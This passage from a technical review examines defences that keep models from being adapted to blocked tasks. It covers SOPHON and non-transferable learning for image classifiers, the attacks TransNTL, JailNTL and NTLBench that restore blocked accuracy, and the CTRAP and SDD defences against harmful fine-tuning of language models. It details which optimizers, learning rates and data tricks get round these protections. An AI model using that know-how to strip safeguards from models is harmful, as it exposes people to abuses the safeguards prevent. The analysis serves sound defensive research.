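| Nesterov | 62.6% | 84.9% | 10.4% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

With Adam and Adadelta, the attacker did much better than training from scratch, which is a partial success by the paper's own definition. The attacker recovered nearly half of the advantage of pre-training with Adam and more than 60% with Adadelta. Adagrad's results had a spread of 32 points, so its average must combine runs that overcame the defense with runs that stayed near chance.

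Deng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the protected model gains 10.1 to 13.4 points over training from scratch but takes ten times the effort, 40 to 50 epochs instead of 3 or 4. That comparison is fair for an attacker who would settle for 63%. However, a new model trained with Adam was at 62.7% after 5 epochs and 63.5% after 20, so more training would probably not have taken it to 75.6% with the same images. The protected weights are still worth having for someone who wants the better model.

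The extra effort is also small in absolute terms. In this experiment, 20 epochs are 5,000 training steps, so 50 epochs are 12,500, about a tenth of the 120,000 steps the defender simulated. Anyone with a single GPU could run that many. Ten times the effort might matter far more for a model that takes weeks to adapt.

### A plateau instead of a trap

Deng and colleagues describe SOPHON as trapping the model in a "hard-to-escape local optimum" on the blocked domain. A local optimum is a set of weights from which every small change raises the attacker's loss. Gradient descent from nearby weights would lead back to it, and an attacker would have to accept a higher loss for a while to escape.

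The optimizer results fit a plateau better. On a plateau, a way out exists, but the loss is so nearly flat that the gradients are too small for an ordinary optimizer to make progress. The two-weight model has a plateau at a = b = 0.01. From there, plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1 took 47 steps to bring the loss below 0.16, while Adam took 8 at the same rate. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the optimizers that rescale their steps were also the ones that escaped. Momentum made no progress in 20,000 steps at a batch size of 50, while Adam reached 75.6% in 12,500 steps.

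Larger steps seem to help Momentum too. At a learning rate of 0.01, the protected model averaged 39.2% after 20 epochs, with a spread of 34.8 points, so some runs escaped. The unprotected model averaged 41.9% at that rate, with a similar spread. Deng and colleagues discount the setting because a rate this high is unsuitable for fine-tuning either model. The averages support this, but an attacker can run the training several times and keep the best result. They did not measure the shape of the loss around the protected weights, so the plateau is still an inference based on which attacks worked.

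The evidence supports the weaker claim that SOPHON delays fine-tuning for much longer than it was trained to. The simulated attackers took 50 steps with Adam. A real attack with Adam was still at 10.0% accuracy after 10 epochs (2,500 steps) and had reached only 23.2% after 15. Few defences last 50 times as long as the attacks they were trained against. But the threat model allows an attacker who knows about SOPHON, and such an attacker needs only a very common optimizer and enough training time.

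The conference reviewers who accepted the paper also pointed out that it tests only some ways to adapt a model. In a later benchmark, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of a SOPHON model on the blocked photographs, and its accuracy on them rose from 24.8% to 72.9%.

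## Attacks that restore blocked performance, 2024–2025

Deng and colleagues undid non-transferable learning (NTL) by fine-tuning on labelled images from the blocked domain, but an attacker may lack such images or the model's weights. In 2024 and 2025, a group centred on the University of Sydney developed two attacks that require less. The first needs the weights and a small amount of permitted data. The second works through a paid service, using unlabelled blocked images and no access to the weights. The group also built a benchmark, NTLBench, which covers attackers with labelled blocked images too. Some of its results seem to contradict those in the SOPHON paper.

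### Failures on slightly altered images

The first attack, TransNTL, exploits a side effect of NTL training. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* describes the attack and reports tests on digit classifiers trained with MNIST permitted and MNIST-M blocked. The test images were MNIST digits with random noise and digits from two sets not used in training. The noise levels in the table are standard deviations.

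| Test images | Ordinary training | NTL | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| MNIST with noise of 0.5 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 9.1% |
| MNIST with noise of 1.0 | 72.1% | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 37.9% | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Synthetic digits | 35.3% | 13.5% | 10.3% |

The defender intended the models to fail only on MNIST-M, but they also failed on noisy MNIST digits that an ordinary classifier labels almost perfectly.

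As noise increases, an ordinary classifier becomes less confident, but the NTL and CUTI-domain models become more confident. They also give every blocked image the same label, much as Zeng and Lu's text models tended to do, and often give that label to noisy permitted images. Because noisy permitted images trigger the same behaviour as blocked ones, an attacker can study and repair that behaviour without any blocked images.

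The researchers trace the problem to the shape of the loss around the trained weights. A minimum is sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat if it raises the loss only slightly. With one weight and a loss of ½kθ², moving θ from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 if k is 1 and by 0.5 if k is 100. The NTL and CUTI-domain models were at a very sharp minimum on permitted images and a much flatter one on blocked images. Earlier research had linked flat minima to behaviour that carries over to new data. On this account, an NTL model's failure carries over to new images, while its correct behaviour is confined to images very like the permitted ones.

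### TransNTL: repairing a model with permitted data

TransNTL fine-tunes every weight on a small sample of labelled permitted images. Each training step has four parts:

1. Measure the ordinary loss on a batch of permitted images.
2. Make altered copies of the batch, for example with added noise, speckle or blur.
3. For each kind of alteration, measure the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the altered images and on the originals. Keep the largest value and add it, with a weight, to the ordinary loss.
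4. Find the small change in the weights that would raise this total the most, and use the gradient at that point to update the model.

Step 3 is self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. The model still classifies clean permitted images correctly, so its predictions on them can serve as training targets for the altered copies. If noise, speckle and blur produce divergences of 0.3, 0.5 and 2.2, the step trains the model on the blurred copies because their divergence is largest. Step 4 flattens the loss around the permitted images.

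The table shows accuracy on blocked images before and after the attack. The attacker had 10% of the permitted data and no blocked data.

| Permitted → blocked | Ordinary training | NTL, before | NTL, after | CUTI-domain, before | CUTI-domain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → other digits | 47.5% | 12.2% | 37.6% | 8.7% | 48.4% |
| SVHN → other digits | 54.7% | 10.6% | 48.2% | 10.9% | 55.3% |
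| CIFAR10 → STL10 | 68.5% | 10.1% | 49.7% | 9.9% | 62.3% |
| STL10 → CIFAR10 | 62.4% | 11.1% | 60.3% | 10.2% | 65.2% |
| VisDA training → validation | 34.0% | 5.5% | 22.5% | 10.3% | 31.2% |

After the attack, the CUTI-domain models were about as accurate on the blocked images as unprotected models, except on STL10, where their accuracy was six points lower. Accuracy on permitted images fell by at most 4.6 points. The attack worked better against CUTI-domain than against NTL on every pair, although CUTI-domain was the newer defence.

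Most of the effect comes from the self-distillation. On CIFAR10 and STL10, fine-tuning an NTL model on permitted images alone left its blocked accuracy at 10.1%. Adding the altered copies raised it to 44.8%, and also flattening the loss raised it to 49.7%. Six older techniques for removing watermarks and backdoors mostly failed with the same data, though one brought a CUTI-domain model's accuracy on CIFAR10 to 50.4% when STL10 was the permitted domain.

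The paper's headline gain of about 72 points comes from a different test, in which the blocked domain is the permitted images with the owner's trigger patch added. NTL uses the model's failure on these patched images to prove ownership. On VisDA, TransNTL raised accuracy on patched images from 17.6% to 89.3% for a CUTI-domain model and from 16.3% to 85.3% for an NTL model, which leaves the owner with little proof. The patch's effect had survived six removal attacks in 2021, and TransNTL, like those attacks, never trains on a patched image with its correct label. Training the model to ignore noise and blur was apparently enough to make it ignore the faint patch as well. Recovery was less complete on CIFAR10, where accuracy on patched images reached 38.3% for NTL and 54.0% for CUTI-domain.

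TransNTL also weakened applicability authorization, which is meant to make a model work only on permitted images that carry a patch. With CIFAR10 as the permitted data, it raised a CUTI-domain model's accuracy on unauthorized images from 37.2% to 63.4%, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary model.

### A defence against TransNTL

In the proposed defense, the owner makes the repair first, adding the divergence from step 3 to the loss during the original training so that the model treats noisy and blurred permitted images like clean ones while still failing on the blocked domain. The defense was tested on CUTI-domain, the more vulnerable method.

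| Permitted → blocked | Version | Permitted, at release | Blocked, at release | Blocked, after TransNTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | Original | 84.3% | 9.9% | 62.3% |
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | With the defence | 83.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| VisDA training → validation | Original | 93.3% | 10.3% | 31.2% |
| VisDA training → validation | With the defence | 95.4% | 7.0% | 23.6% |

The defence stopped the attack completely on one pair but only partly on the other, where an ordinary model scores 34.0%. It should also help honest users with noisy images. But it trains on the kinds of alteration the attacker is expected to use, so an attacker could try others. It also doesn't directly address an attacker who has blocked images.

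### Disguising the images instead of changing the model

Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2025) showed in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* that keeping the weights private and selling access, a possible response to TransNTL, is not enough to protect a model. Their attack, JailNTL, leaves the model unchanged and alters blocked images to look like permitted ones before they reach it.

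The attacker needs about 1% of the permitted data, some unlabelled images from the blocked domain, and access to a service that returns the model's score for each class. The attacker could be a paying customer who wants to use the model for something the contract forbids, or someone who has stolen a customer's access and data.

JailNTL trains a disguising network to alter blocked images so that they fool a discriminator trained on real permitted images, as in the generative adversarial network of source-only NTL. This alone could produce convincing permitted images with the wrong contents, such as a cat in place of a truck. A third network therefore reconstructs the original image from the disguised one, and the loss includes the average difference between the original and the reconstruction. Reconstruction would be impossible if the disguise erased the truck. The same process also runs in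 reverse, from permitted images to blocked ones and back, with its own discriminator.

These parts depend only on the images. Two further terms use the model's answers, and exploit the same behaviour as TransNTL:

- The confidence term compares how certain the model is about disguised images and about real permitted ones.
- The class-balance term compares how evenly the model spreads its predictions over the classes. In a batch of five images, the entropy of the predictions (a measure of spread) is 0 if they all get the same label and 1.61 if each gets a different one. If permitted images are at 1.61 and disguised images at 0, the term is 1.61, and it falls as the disguised images start to get different labels.

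The attacker cannot calculate gradients through a model on someone else's server, so JailNTL estimates them by slightly changing the model's inputs and measuring how its scores change.

The table compares JailNTL with TransNTL, which needs access to the model's weights. Both attackers had 1% of the permitted data, and the figures are accuracies on blocked images.

| Permitted → blocked | Defence | At release | TransNTL | JailNTL |
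|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | NTL | 9.8% | 27.2% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR10 → STL10 | CUTI-domain | 9.0% | 60.3% | 64.7% |
| STL10 → CIFAR10 | NTL | 11.0% | 37.7% | 39.8% |
| STL10 → CIFAR10 | CUTI-domain | 9.9% | 55.9% | 43.5% |
| VisDA training → validation | NTL | 6.7% | 11.1% | 21.7% |
| VisDA training → validation | CUTI-domain | 10.0% | 33.5% | 25.4% |

JailNTL raised accuracy on blocked images by up to 55.7 points. It did better than TransNTL in four of the six tests, with less access to the model. It lowered accuracy on permitted images by at most 4.4 points, compared with 18.1 for TransNTL. Xiang and colleagues disguised every image because they assumed that the attacker could not tell the two kinds apart. An attacker who could tell them apart could avoid the loss on permitted images by disguising only the blocked ones.

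The results on VisDA look weak, and the researchers attribute this to the larger gap between its permitted images, which are computer renderings, and its blocked ones, which are photographs. But an ordinary classifier scored only 34.0% on those photographs in the TransNTL tests, so there was less accuracy to recover. JailNTL also worked on three other networks with CIFAR10 as the permitted domain, reaching 49.2% to 68.2% accuracy on STL10.

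Returning only the predicted label, without scores, would probably do little to stop JailNTL. With both model-based terms removed, so that training never used the protected model, the attack still reached 59.6% on STL10 against NTL, compared with 61.4% for the full version. The terms mattered more with the domains swapped, where they raised accuracy on CIFAR10 from 32.3% to 39.8%. Removing the reconstruction and the reverse process had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy on STL10 from 64.7% to 14.9% in the attack on CUTI-domain.

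### NTLBench: what the defences cost

Developers had tested these defences on different networks and datasets, and often against no attacks. In 2025, Hong and colleagues put NTL, CUTI-domain, H-NTL, SOPHON and CUPI-domain (a 2024 relative of CUTI-domain) into one framework, NTLBench. It covers five network families, 15 attacks, and nine groups of datasets with more than 116 domain pairs.

The main results come from the image classifier VGG-13, trained for up to 50 epochs. Each method uses whichever of five values around its published settings gave the best overall score on held-out images. This score is the average of accuracy on permitted images and the error rate on blocked ones, so a model with 80% accuracy on permitted images and 10% on blocked ones gets (80 + 90) ÷ 2 = 85.

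All five methods reduced accuracy on blocked images. The table shows how much they also reduced accuracy on permitted images, on average and for two of the groups.

| Method | Average of nine groups | CIFAR10 and STL10 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.0% | 88.2% | 66.4% |
| NTL | 76.3% | 83.9% | 64.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 76.9% | 85.1% | 56.7% |
| H-NTL | 79.0% | 87.2% | 51.1% |
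| SOPHON | 74.4% | 69.5% | 45.9% |
| CUPI-domain | 69.6% | 86.0% | 11.6% |

The averages hide large failures on varied images. On DomainNet, accuracy on permitted images fell from 45.6% to 7.6% with NTL, 14.0% with CUTI-domain, 0.8% with CUPI-domain and 33.3% with H-NTL. Protection could also achieve little there, because an ordinary model scored only 9.9% on blocked images. By the benchmark's overall score, an owner would have done better to leave the model unprotected (67.9) than to use H-NTL (65.6) or NTL (53.1).

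SOPHON did badly even on small photographs. It lost 18.7 points of accuracy on the permitted CIFAR10 and STL10 images and still scored 24.8% on the blocked ones, while every other method scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. Deng and colleagues had reported losses of about four points on each of five networks.

### Fifteen attacks on five defences

Hong and colleagues ran the attacks on CIFAR10 and STL10 only, and gave the attacker 10% of the training data. The attacks fall into three groups:

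- Five use labelled permitted images: TransNTL and four kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, which keep or reset the last layer and then train either the whole network or only that layer.
- Six use unlabelled blocked images.
- Four use labelled blocked images, with the same four kinds of fine-tuning.

The second group comes from source-free domain adaptation, which tries to adapt a trained model to new conditions without its original training data. A hospital might use it to adapt a classifier to a new scanner. One of the six methods, SHOT, freezes the last layer and trains the rest of the network to give confident predictions that are spread evenly over the classes. It also groups images with similar features and uses the groups as provisional labels. NTL models tend to put all blocked images in one class, so SHOT's training for evenly spread predictions is well suited to restoring their performance.

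The table gives the highest accuracy on blocked images that any attack of each kind reached. An ordinary model scores 65.7% without further training.

| Method | At release | Permitted data, ordinary fine-tuning | Permitted data, TransNTL | Unlabelled blocked data | Labelled blocked data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTL | 9.9% | 10.0% | 44.3% | 52.8% | 37.8% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 10.9% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 15.9% |
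| H-NTL | 9.9% | 16.2% | 63.7% | 42.1% | 53.3% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 38.1% | 60.1% | 56.7% | 72.9% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 11.4% | 60.6% | 43.6% | 58.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on permitted images has almost no effect on four of the five methods, which confirms the findings from 2021. It does help against SOPHON, and there it also raised accuracy on permitted images from 69.5% to as much as 83.4%, repairing some of the damage the protection had caused. TransNTL raised blocked accuracy to 44–64% for every method, including H-NTL and SOPHON, which the original TransNTL paper had not attacked.

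The six methods for unlabelled data gave very uneven results. PLUE did best against NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain. SHOT did best against SOPHON but had no effect on CUPI-domain. Two methods reduced the NTL and CUTI-domain models to about 10% accuracy on both domains, destroying the models. An attacker with a few labelled images to check against could run all six methods and keep the best result, so the highest figure is a reasonable estimate of the risk.

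The benchmark's tables show how much of the blocked performance returned. They do not include a network trained from scratch on the attacker's images, so readers cannot tell whether the protected weights still gave the attacker an advantage, which is the standard Deng et al. and Ding et al. used.

### Why the fine-tuning results conflict

The last column of that table is hard to reconcile with Deng and colleagues' tests, in which NTL models were easy to fine-tune and SOPHON models resisted. In NTLBench, the same kind of attack recovered most of the blocked accuracy from SOPHON and much less from NTL and CUTI-domain. It often ruined accuracy on both the permitted and blocked domains. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned every weight of a CUTI-domain model and kept its last layer, accuracy fell to 10.1% on permitted images and 8.8% on blocked ones.

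Ding and colleagues provide a third set of results, from a network in the same family as the benchmark's.

| | Deng and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | CAFormer | VGG-11 | VGG-13 without batch normalization |
| Permitted → blocked | ImageNette → CIFAR-10 | MNIST → USPS | CIFAR10 and STL10 |
| Attacker's share of the training data | Half | 10% | 10% |
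| Optimizer | Momentum | Adam | – |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 | – |
| Length of attack | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | Up to 50 epochs |
| NTL, all weights updated | 84.4–86.7% | 60–79% | 17.6–37.8% |
| CUTI-domain, all weights updated | – | 56–96% | 8.8–15.9% |

The amount of data cannot fully explain the results. A smaller sample should hinder the attacker, but Ding and colleagues also used a 10% sample and recovered most of the accuracy, though on digits, which are much easier than photographs. A small sample also does not explain why a network would drop to chance accuracy on both domains. The type of network is not a sufficient explanation either, since both VGG networks have similar designs.

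The most likely cause is how the benchmark's attacks were tuned. Hong and colleagues searched for good settings when training the defences, but they report only one result for each attack and no search over the attacker's learning rate. The choice of learning rate explains the wide range of Ding and colleagues' results for CUTI-domain, where the attack did worst at the highest rate.

The overconfidence that TransNTL exploits suggests why fine-tuning can fail at higher learning rates. Such confidence requires very large class scores, which probably means that some internal features are large too. Suppose a class score is a weight times a feature h, and the model is confidently wrong. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, one step changes the weight by 0.01 × h and the score by 0.01 × h². The score changes by only 0.01 if h is 1, but by 100 if h is 100, and training is then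 likely to become unstable. Batch normalization, which rescales features inside a network, would limit this, but the benchmark's VGG-13 does not have it. No one has tested this explanation directly, and it fits CUTI-domain better than NTL, which was easier to fine-tune at the higher learning rates in Ding and colleagues' tests.

NTLBench's own results are the strongest evidence that the failed attacks do not show resistance. PLUE raised the CUTI-domain model's accuracy on blocked images to 63.8% without using any labels, while fine-tuning with labels reached at most 15.9%. For NTL, the figures were 52.8% and 37.8%. An attacker with labels can still use PLUE, so having labels cannot make the attacker's best result worse. The models still contained what was needed to classify the blocked images, but the fine-tuning recipe failed to recover it.

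The success of attacks on H-NTL also depends heavily on the fine-tuning recipe. Fine-tuning the whole network reached 53.3% accuracy on blocked images when the attacker kept the last layer, but only 10.4% when the attacker reset it. On Deng and colleagues' undefended classifier, the same choice changed accuracy by only 0.3 points.

NTL and CUTI-domain do not resist fine-tuning. Deng et al. and Ding et al. both found attacks that work. One working attack shows that a defence is weak, but an attack may fail only because it was badly tuned. The benchmark's results for labelled data should not be used to rank the five methods.

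The attack succeeded against SOPHON, probably because the permitted and blocked tasks were too similar. CIFAR-10 and STL10 contain nearly the same animals and vehicles. SOPHON alternates between spoiling the blocked task and repairing the permitted one, so when the two tasks share classes, each repair step probably teaches some of what the previous step tried to remove. The use of a VGG network doesn't explain the result on its own, since Deng and colleagues also protected one and held the attacker to 18.0%. Their network, however, had already been trained on ImageNette, whose classes mostly differ from those of CIFAR-10. Before the attack, the protected model scored 69.5% on permitted images and 24.8% on blocked ones, which suggests that SOPHON had achieved neither of its aims.

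SOPHON also needs a lot of training, and more of it might have produced a better model than the one Hong and colleagues attacked. Even so, an owner who applied the method to a new network and two closely related domains, and searched moderately for good settings, would have ended up with a model that was worse at its permitted task and still easy to fine-tune for the blocked one.

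## Language models trained to collapse under harmful fine-tuning: CTRAP and SDD, 2025

The defences for image classifiers all try to stop an attacker from teaching the model the blocked task, and most failed once the attacker found a better training method. In 2025, researchers working on language models instead let the attacker train on harmful answers, but prepared the weights so that this training would damage the model's other abilities.

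### Relearning within 400 steps

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. In *CTRAP*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested two unlearning defences on Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-weight language model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes harmful answers less likely, and its training signal weakens as those answers become rare. RepNoise moves the model's internal features for harmful text towards random noise. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 500 harmful examples and tested it on 500 unseen harmful prompts.

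At first, models with either defence gave fewer harmful answers than an undefended model and had a higher loss on harmful text. But the loss fell quickly, and after about 400 steps it was close to the undefended model's. At the paper's usual batch size of ten, 400 steps are eight passes through the attacker's data.

Yi and colleagues argue that an unlearned model can pick up harmful behaviour again because of what they call general adaptability. The model can still understand language, reason and learn from examples, so it doesn't need the knowledge that the defender removed. They conclude that harmful training should make the model lose these general abilities too.

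The experiment shows that relearning is fast but not why. Unlearning may only have made the harmful behaviour dormant, as Sondej and colleagues suspect of similar methods. *Deep Ignorance* gives some support to this view for specialised knowledge, because a model that had never seen the unwanted material was slow to learn it even though its general abilities were intact. Yi and colleagues' explanation fits their own test better, because a model can answer some of the prompts without specialised knowledge as long as it doesn't refuse. Two of the sample prompts ask for the worst curse words in the United States and the best place to break the speed limit.

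### The collapse trap

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", defines collapse as assigning high probability to one fixed token, such as "error", at every position, whatever the preceding text. The collapse loss is the average of −ln(p) over ordinary dialogue, where p is the probability of that token. This is the usual cross-entropy loss with the fixed token as the correct answer at every position, so a low loss means the model has collapsed.

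The defender sets the trap during safety training, by minimising

L(θ) = ℓ(θ) + λ · ℓ_collapse(θ − α·g)

where θ is the weights, ℓ is the ordinary loss on safety-training data, and g is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers. The step size α and the weight λ are both 0.1 by default. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Compute g on a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers.
2. Subtract α·g from a copy of the weights, which gives the model as it would be after one step of harmful fine-tuning.
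3. Measure the copy's collapse loss on ordinary dialogue.
4. Measure the original model's loss on the safety-training data, which contains safe answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones.
5. Change the original weights to lower the total.

Suppose one set of weights has a safety-training loss of 0.50 and a collapse loss of 12 after the simulated step, and another set has losses of 0.55 and 2. With the collapse loss weighted by 0.1, the totals are 1.70 and 0.75. Minimizing the total favors the second set, which is slightly worse at its normal work and much closer to collapse after a harmful step. The safety-training loss keeps the released model from collapsing, since a model that outputs "error" everywhere would have a very high safety-training loss.

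MLAC and SOPHON also simulate attackers, but they measure how badly the attacked model does on the blocked task, whereas CTRAP measures its performance on everything else. *Antibody* (2026) describes a method that simulates a similar harmful step but trains the model to keep refusing after it. SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), simulates no attacker and instead trains the model so that the harmful and ordinary gradients point in opposing directions.

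The CTRAP paper is inconsistent about how the collapse loss changes during an attack. Its equation implies that the loss falls as the model collapses, but the text accompanying its graphs describes a sharp rise during harmful fine-tuning and treats this as a sign that the trap has worked. The sample answers fit the equation. When asked for the worst curse words after an attack, the CTRAP model began "There are no" and then repeated "error" hundreds of times. The graphs may show another quantity, such as the ordinary loss on dialogue, which would rise as the model collapsed.

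Further fine-tuning on the attacker's data should also push the probability of "error" back down, because harmful answers consist of ordinary words and a model that predicts "error" everywhere has a high loss on them. CTRAP simulates only one fine-tuning step, so its formula does not control what happens after hundreds.

### Harmful scores on three models

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. The provider trains for 20 epochs with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001. The provider and the attacker use different examples from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts and answers.

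The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to 1,000 new BeaverTails prompts that a classifier labels harmful, based on both the prompt and the answer. The undefended models had ordinary safety training. In these tests, the attacker uploaded only harmful examples.

| Harmful examples | Gemma2-9B, undefended | Gemma2-9B, CTRAP | Llama2-7B, undefended | Llama2-7B, CTRAP | Qwen2-7B, undefended | Qwen2-7B, CTRAP |
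|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 22.6 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 43.8 | 2.5 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 44.0 | 12.8 | 30.6 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 11.3 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 36.7 | 1.6 |

With 500 examples, the best of the four rival defences scored 58.0 on Gemma2, 44.2 on Llama2 and 30.9 on Qwen2. Booster, which trains a model so that a simulated harmful step reduces its harmful loss by less, scored 68.4 on Llama2, which was worse than using no defence.

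The protection weakened on two of the three models as the attack grew, but showed no sign of weakening on Qwen2. Because every attack lasted 20 epochs, more examples also meant more training, from 200 steps with 100 examples to 1,000 steps with 500. On Llama2, the score rose from 2.7 after 600 steps to 30.7 after 1,000. This looks more like a delay than a lasting block, and the paper did not test longer attacks.

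An attacker could also hide harmful examples in an innocent-looking dataset. Yi and colleagues tested this by mixing them with SST2, a set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. When a quarter of the data was harmful, CTRAP scored 3.3 on Gemma2, 5.0 on Llama2 and 0.9 on Qwen2, compared with 28.4, 30.2 and 21.8 for the undefended models. Booster did slightly better on Llama2, at 3.9.

A model can get a low harmful score because it refuses, because it outputs nonsense or because the attack has barely changed it, so the score doesn't measure collapse. The paper's only evidence for collapse is its loss graphs and sample answers, and it doesn't test general ability after an attack. It also doesn't report how well the models classified sentences after training on mixed data, which would show the effect on an innocent customer.

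### Costs and sensitivity

CTRAP caused little harm to customers with clean data. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned the three models on 500 examples from each of three harmless tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | Undefended | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentences (SST2) | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 85.6% | 84.9% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 40.7% | 40.7% |

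The averages on mathematics are equal, but the score fell from 60.5% to 57.5% on Qwen2 and rose from 50.7% to 53.8% on Gemma2. CTRAP therefore comes close to meeting the trainability condition, which is that harmless fine-tuning should still work, at least for these tasks.

Setting the trap takes more care. Yi and colleagues varied λ and α one at a time and attacked with 100 harmful examples. The results at the default settings match those for Llama2, which scored 13.0 in that attack without a defense.

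| Value | Harmful score with λ at this value | Harmful score with α at this value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.0 | 12.2 |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 10.8 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 10.5 |

Setting λ to 1 or the step size α to 0.01 left almost no protection. Accuracy on the harmless sentence task still stayed between 91% and 93% throughout, so a provider who checked only that accuracy would not notice a badly set trap. Yi and colleagues suggest that a step of the wrong size imitates a real attack poorly. If so, the best α may depend on the attacker's settings.

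Safety training with CTRAP took 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training and needed 6.72 GB more graphics memory. The provider does this training only once, however many customers fine-tune the model later. The extra work comes from computing three gradients per update, one each for the harmful step, the collapse loss and the safety-training data. An exact calculation would need more, so CTRAP probably uses the same kind of first-order approximation as SOPHON.

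These results are weak evidence that the defense would protect published weights. The attack's learning rate was a fiftieth of the 0.0005 the defenders used for safety training. At that rate, 100 harmful examples raised the undefended Gemma2's score only to 7.1, so the attack was mild. Someone holding the weights could raise the rate, or add ordinary dialogue to the data to keep the model from collapsing. Zloczower and colleagues later attacked both CTRAP and SDD at learning rates up to ten times as high.

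### Fluent answers to the wrong question

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker has the model's weights. Most safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but they argue that a model only needs to avoid giving harmful answers, and that one that can no longer follow any instruction meets this looser goal.

Self-degraded defense (SDD) needs no simulated attacker. The developer prepares a special dataset and then trains on it in the usual way:

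1. Collect 8,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, with equal numbers from each of 14 categories of harm.
2. Pair each prompt with a random answer from two public collections of good answers to harmless questions. One request for help with cyberbullying a child, for example, gets a short biography of J.K. Rowling.
3. Measure how similar the prompt and the answer are in meaning, using a separate language model. If the similarity is above a threshold, draw another answer. This prevents a question about bombs from getting an answer about explosives.
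4. Fine-tune the model on the pairs for 500 steps of 24 examples each, at a learning rate of 0.0000005.

The resulting model responds to harmful prompts with fluent text on another subject. Since this may confuse users, Chen and colleagues also made a version that begins with a one-sentence refusal and then gives the unrelated answer. This version gave explicit refusals more often than the standard one and resisted attacks about as well.

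### Whether the damage reaches ordinary prompts

Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on harmful answers makes its original answers less likely. With SDD, those original answers are good, helpful text, so they infer that an attacker who does this will damage the model's ability to write good text in general.

They support the first step with a formula. Let x be a harmful prompt, y_c the attacker's harmful answer and y_o the model's original answer. The attacker is supposed to maximise

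A ÷ (A + B), where A = π*(y_c|x)/π(y_c|x) and B = π*(y_o|x)/π(y_o|x)

Here π is the model's probability for an answer and π* is the probability under the attacker's ideal model. The paper concludes that maximising the formula lowers π*(y_o|x), but π* is fixed and the attacker can change only π. Suppose the ideal model gives the harmful answer 90% and the original answer 10%, while the released model gives them 10% and 90%. Then A is 9, B is 0.11 and the formula gives 0.99. After a perfect attack, π equals π*, so A and B are both 1 and the formula gives 0.5. As written, the formula therefore gives a successful attack a lower score than no attack.

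The first step is still true for a simpler reason. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 100%, so making the harmful answer more likely leaves less probability for the others.

The second step does not follow from it. The attack lowers the probability of the Rowling biography as an answer to the cyberbullying prompt. The attacker's loss doesn't directly involve the probability of the same biography as an answer to "Who is J.K. Rowling?" Answers to ordinary prompts could get worse because the same weights handle both, but the attack could also teach the model to stop changing the subject. The harmful examples also train a useful skill, answering the question asked, which SDD had taught the model not to do for such prompts.

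Chen and colleagues also present a theorem about an idealised model that relies on both reliable and misleading features. They treat the fine-tuned model as a weighted average of the original model and a nearly ideal harmful model. According to the theorem, general accuracy falls after fine-tuning in some settings where the original model has more reliable features and fewer misleading ones than the harmful model.

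One step of the proof can't hold as written. After cancelling terms, it requires

(1 − p)(n_s + 2n_so) + m_v + 2n_vo < 0

where p is a probability and the other symbols count features, so nothing on the left can be negative. The step demands more than the theorem needs, and suitable settings do exist. For example, give the original model 10 reliable features and 1 misleading one, and the harmful model 2 and 8, with no features in common and p at 0.5. The quantity that determines accuracy is then 10.5 before fine-tuning and at most 5.5 afterwards.

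The theorem does not imply that real language models have such settings or that SDD creates them. It is also not specific to SDD, so if it applied to real models, harmful fine-tuning could also degrade an undefended one.

### Results for SDD

Chen and colleagues attacked Llama2-7B and its chat version, which has had instruction and safety training, by fine-tuning them on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The table shows the harmfulness rate, the share of answers that received the worst possible rating.

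| Model | At release | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 26.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama2-7B with SDD | 15.1% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 18.1% |
| Llama2-7B-chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Llama2-7B-chat with SDD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under TAR, the defence that trains against simulated attackers, the chat model's rate reached 60.0% with 100 examples. Chen and colleagues also report that SDD withstood attacks with 20 times as much data and protected two smaller models, Phi-2 and GLM-3.

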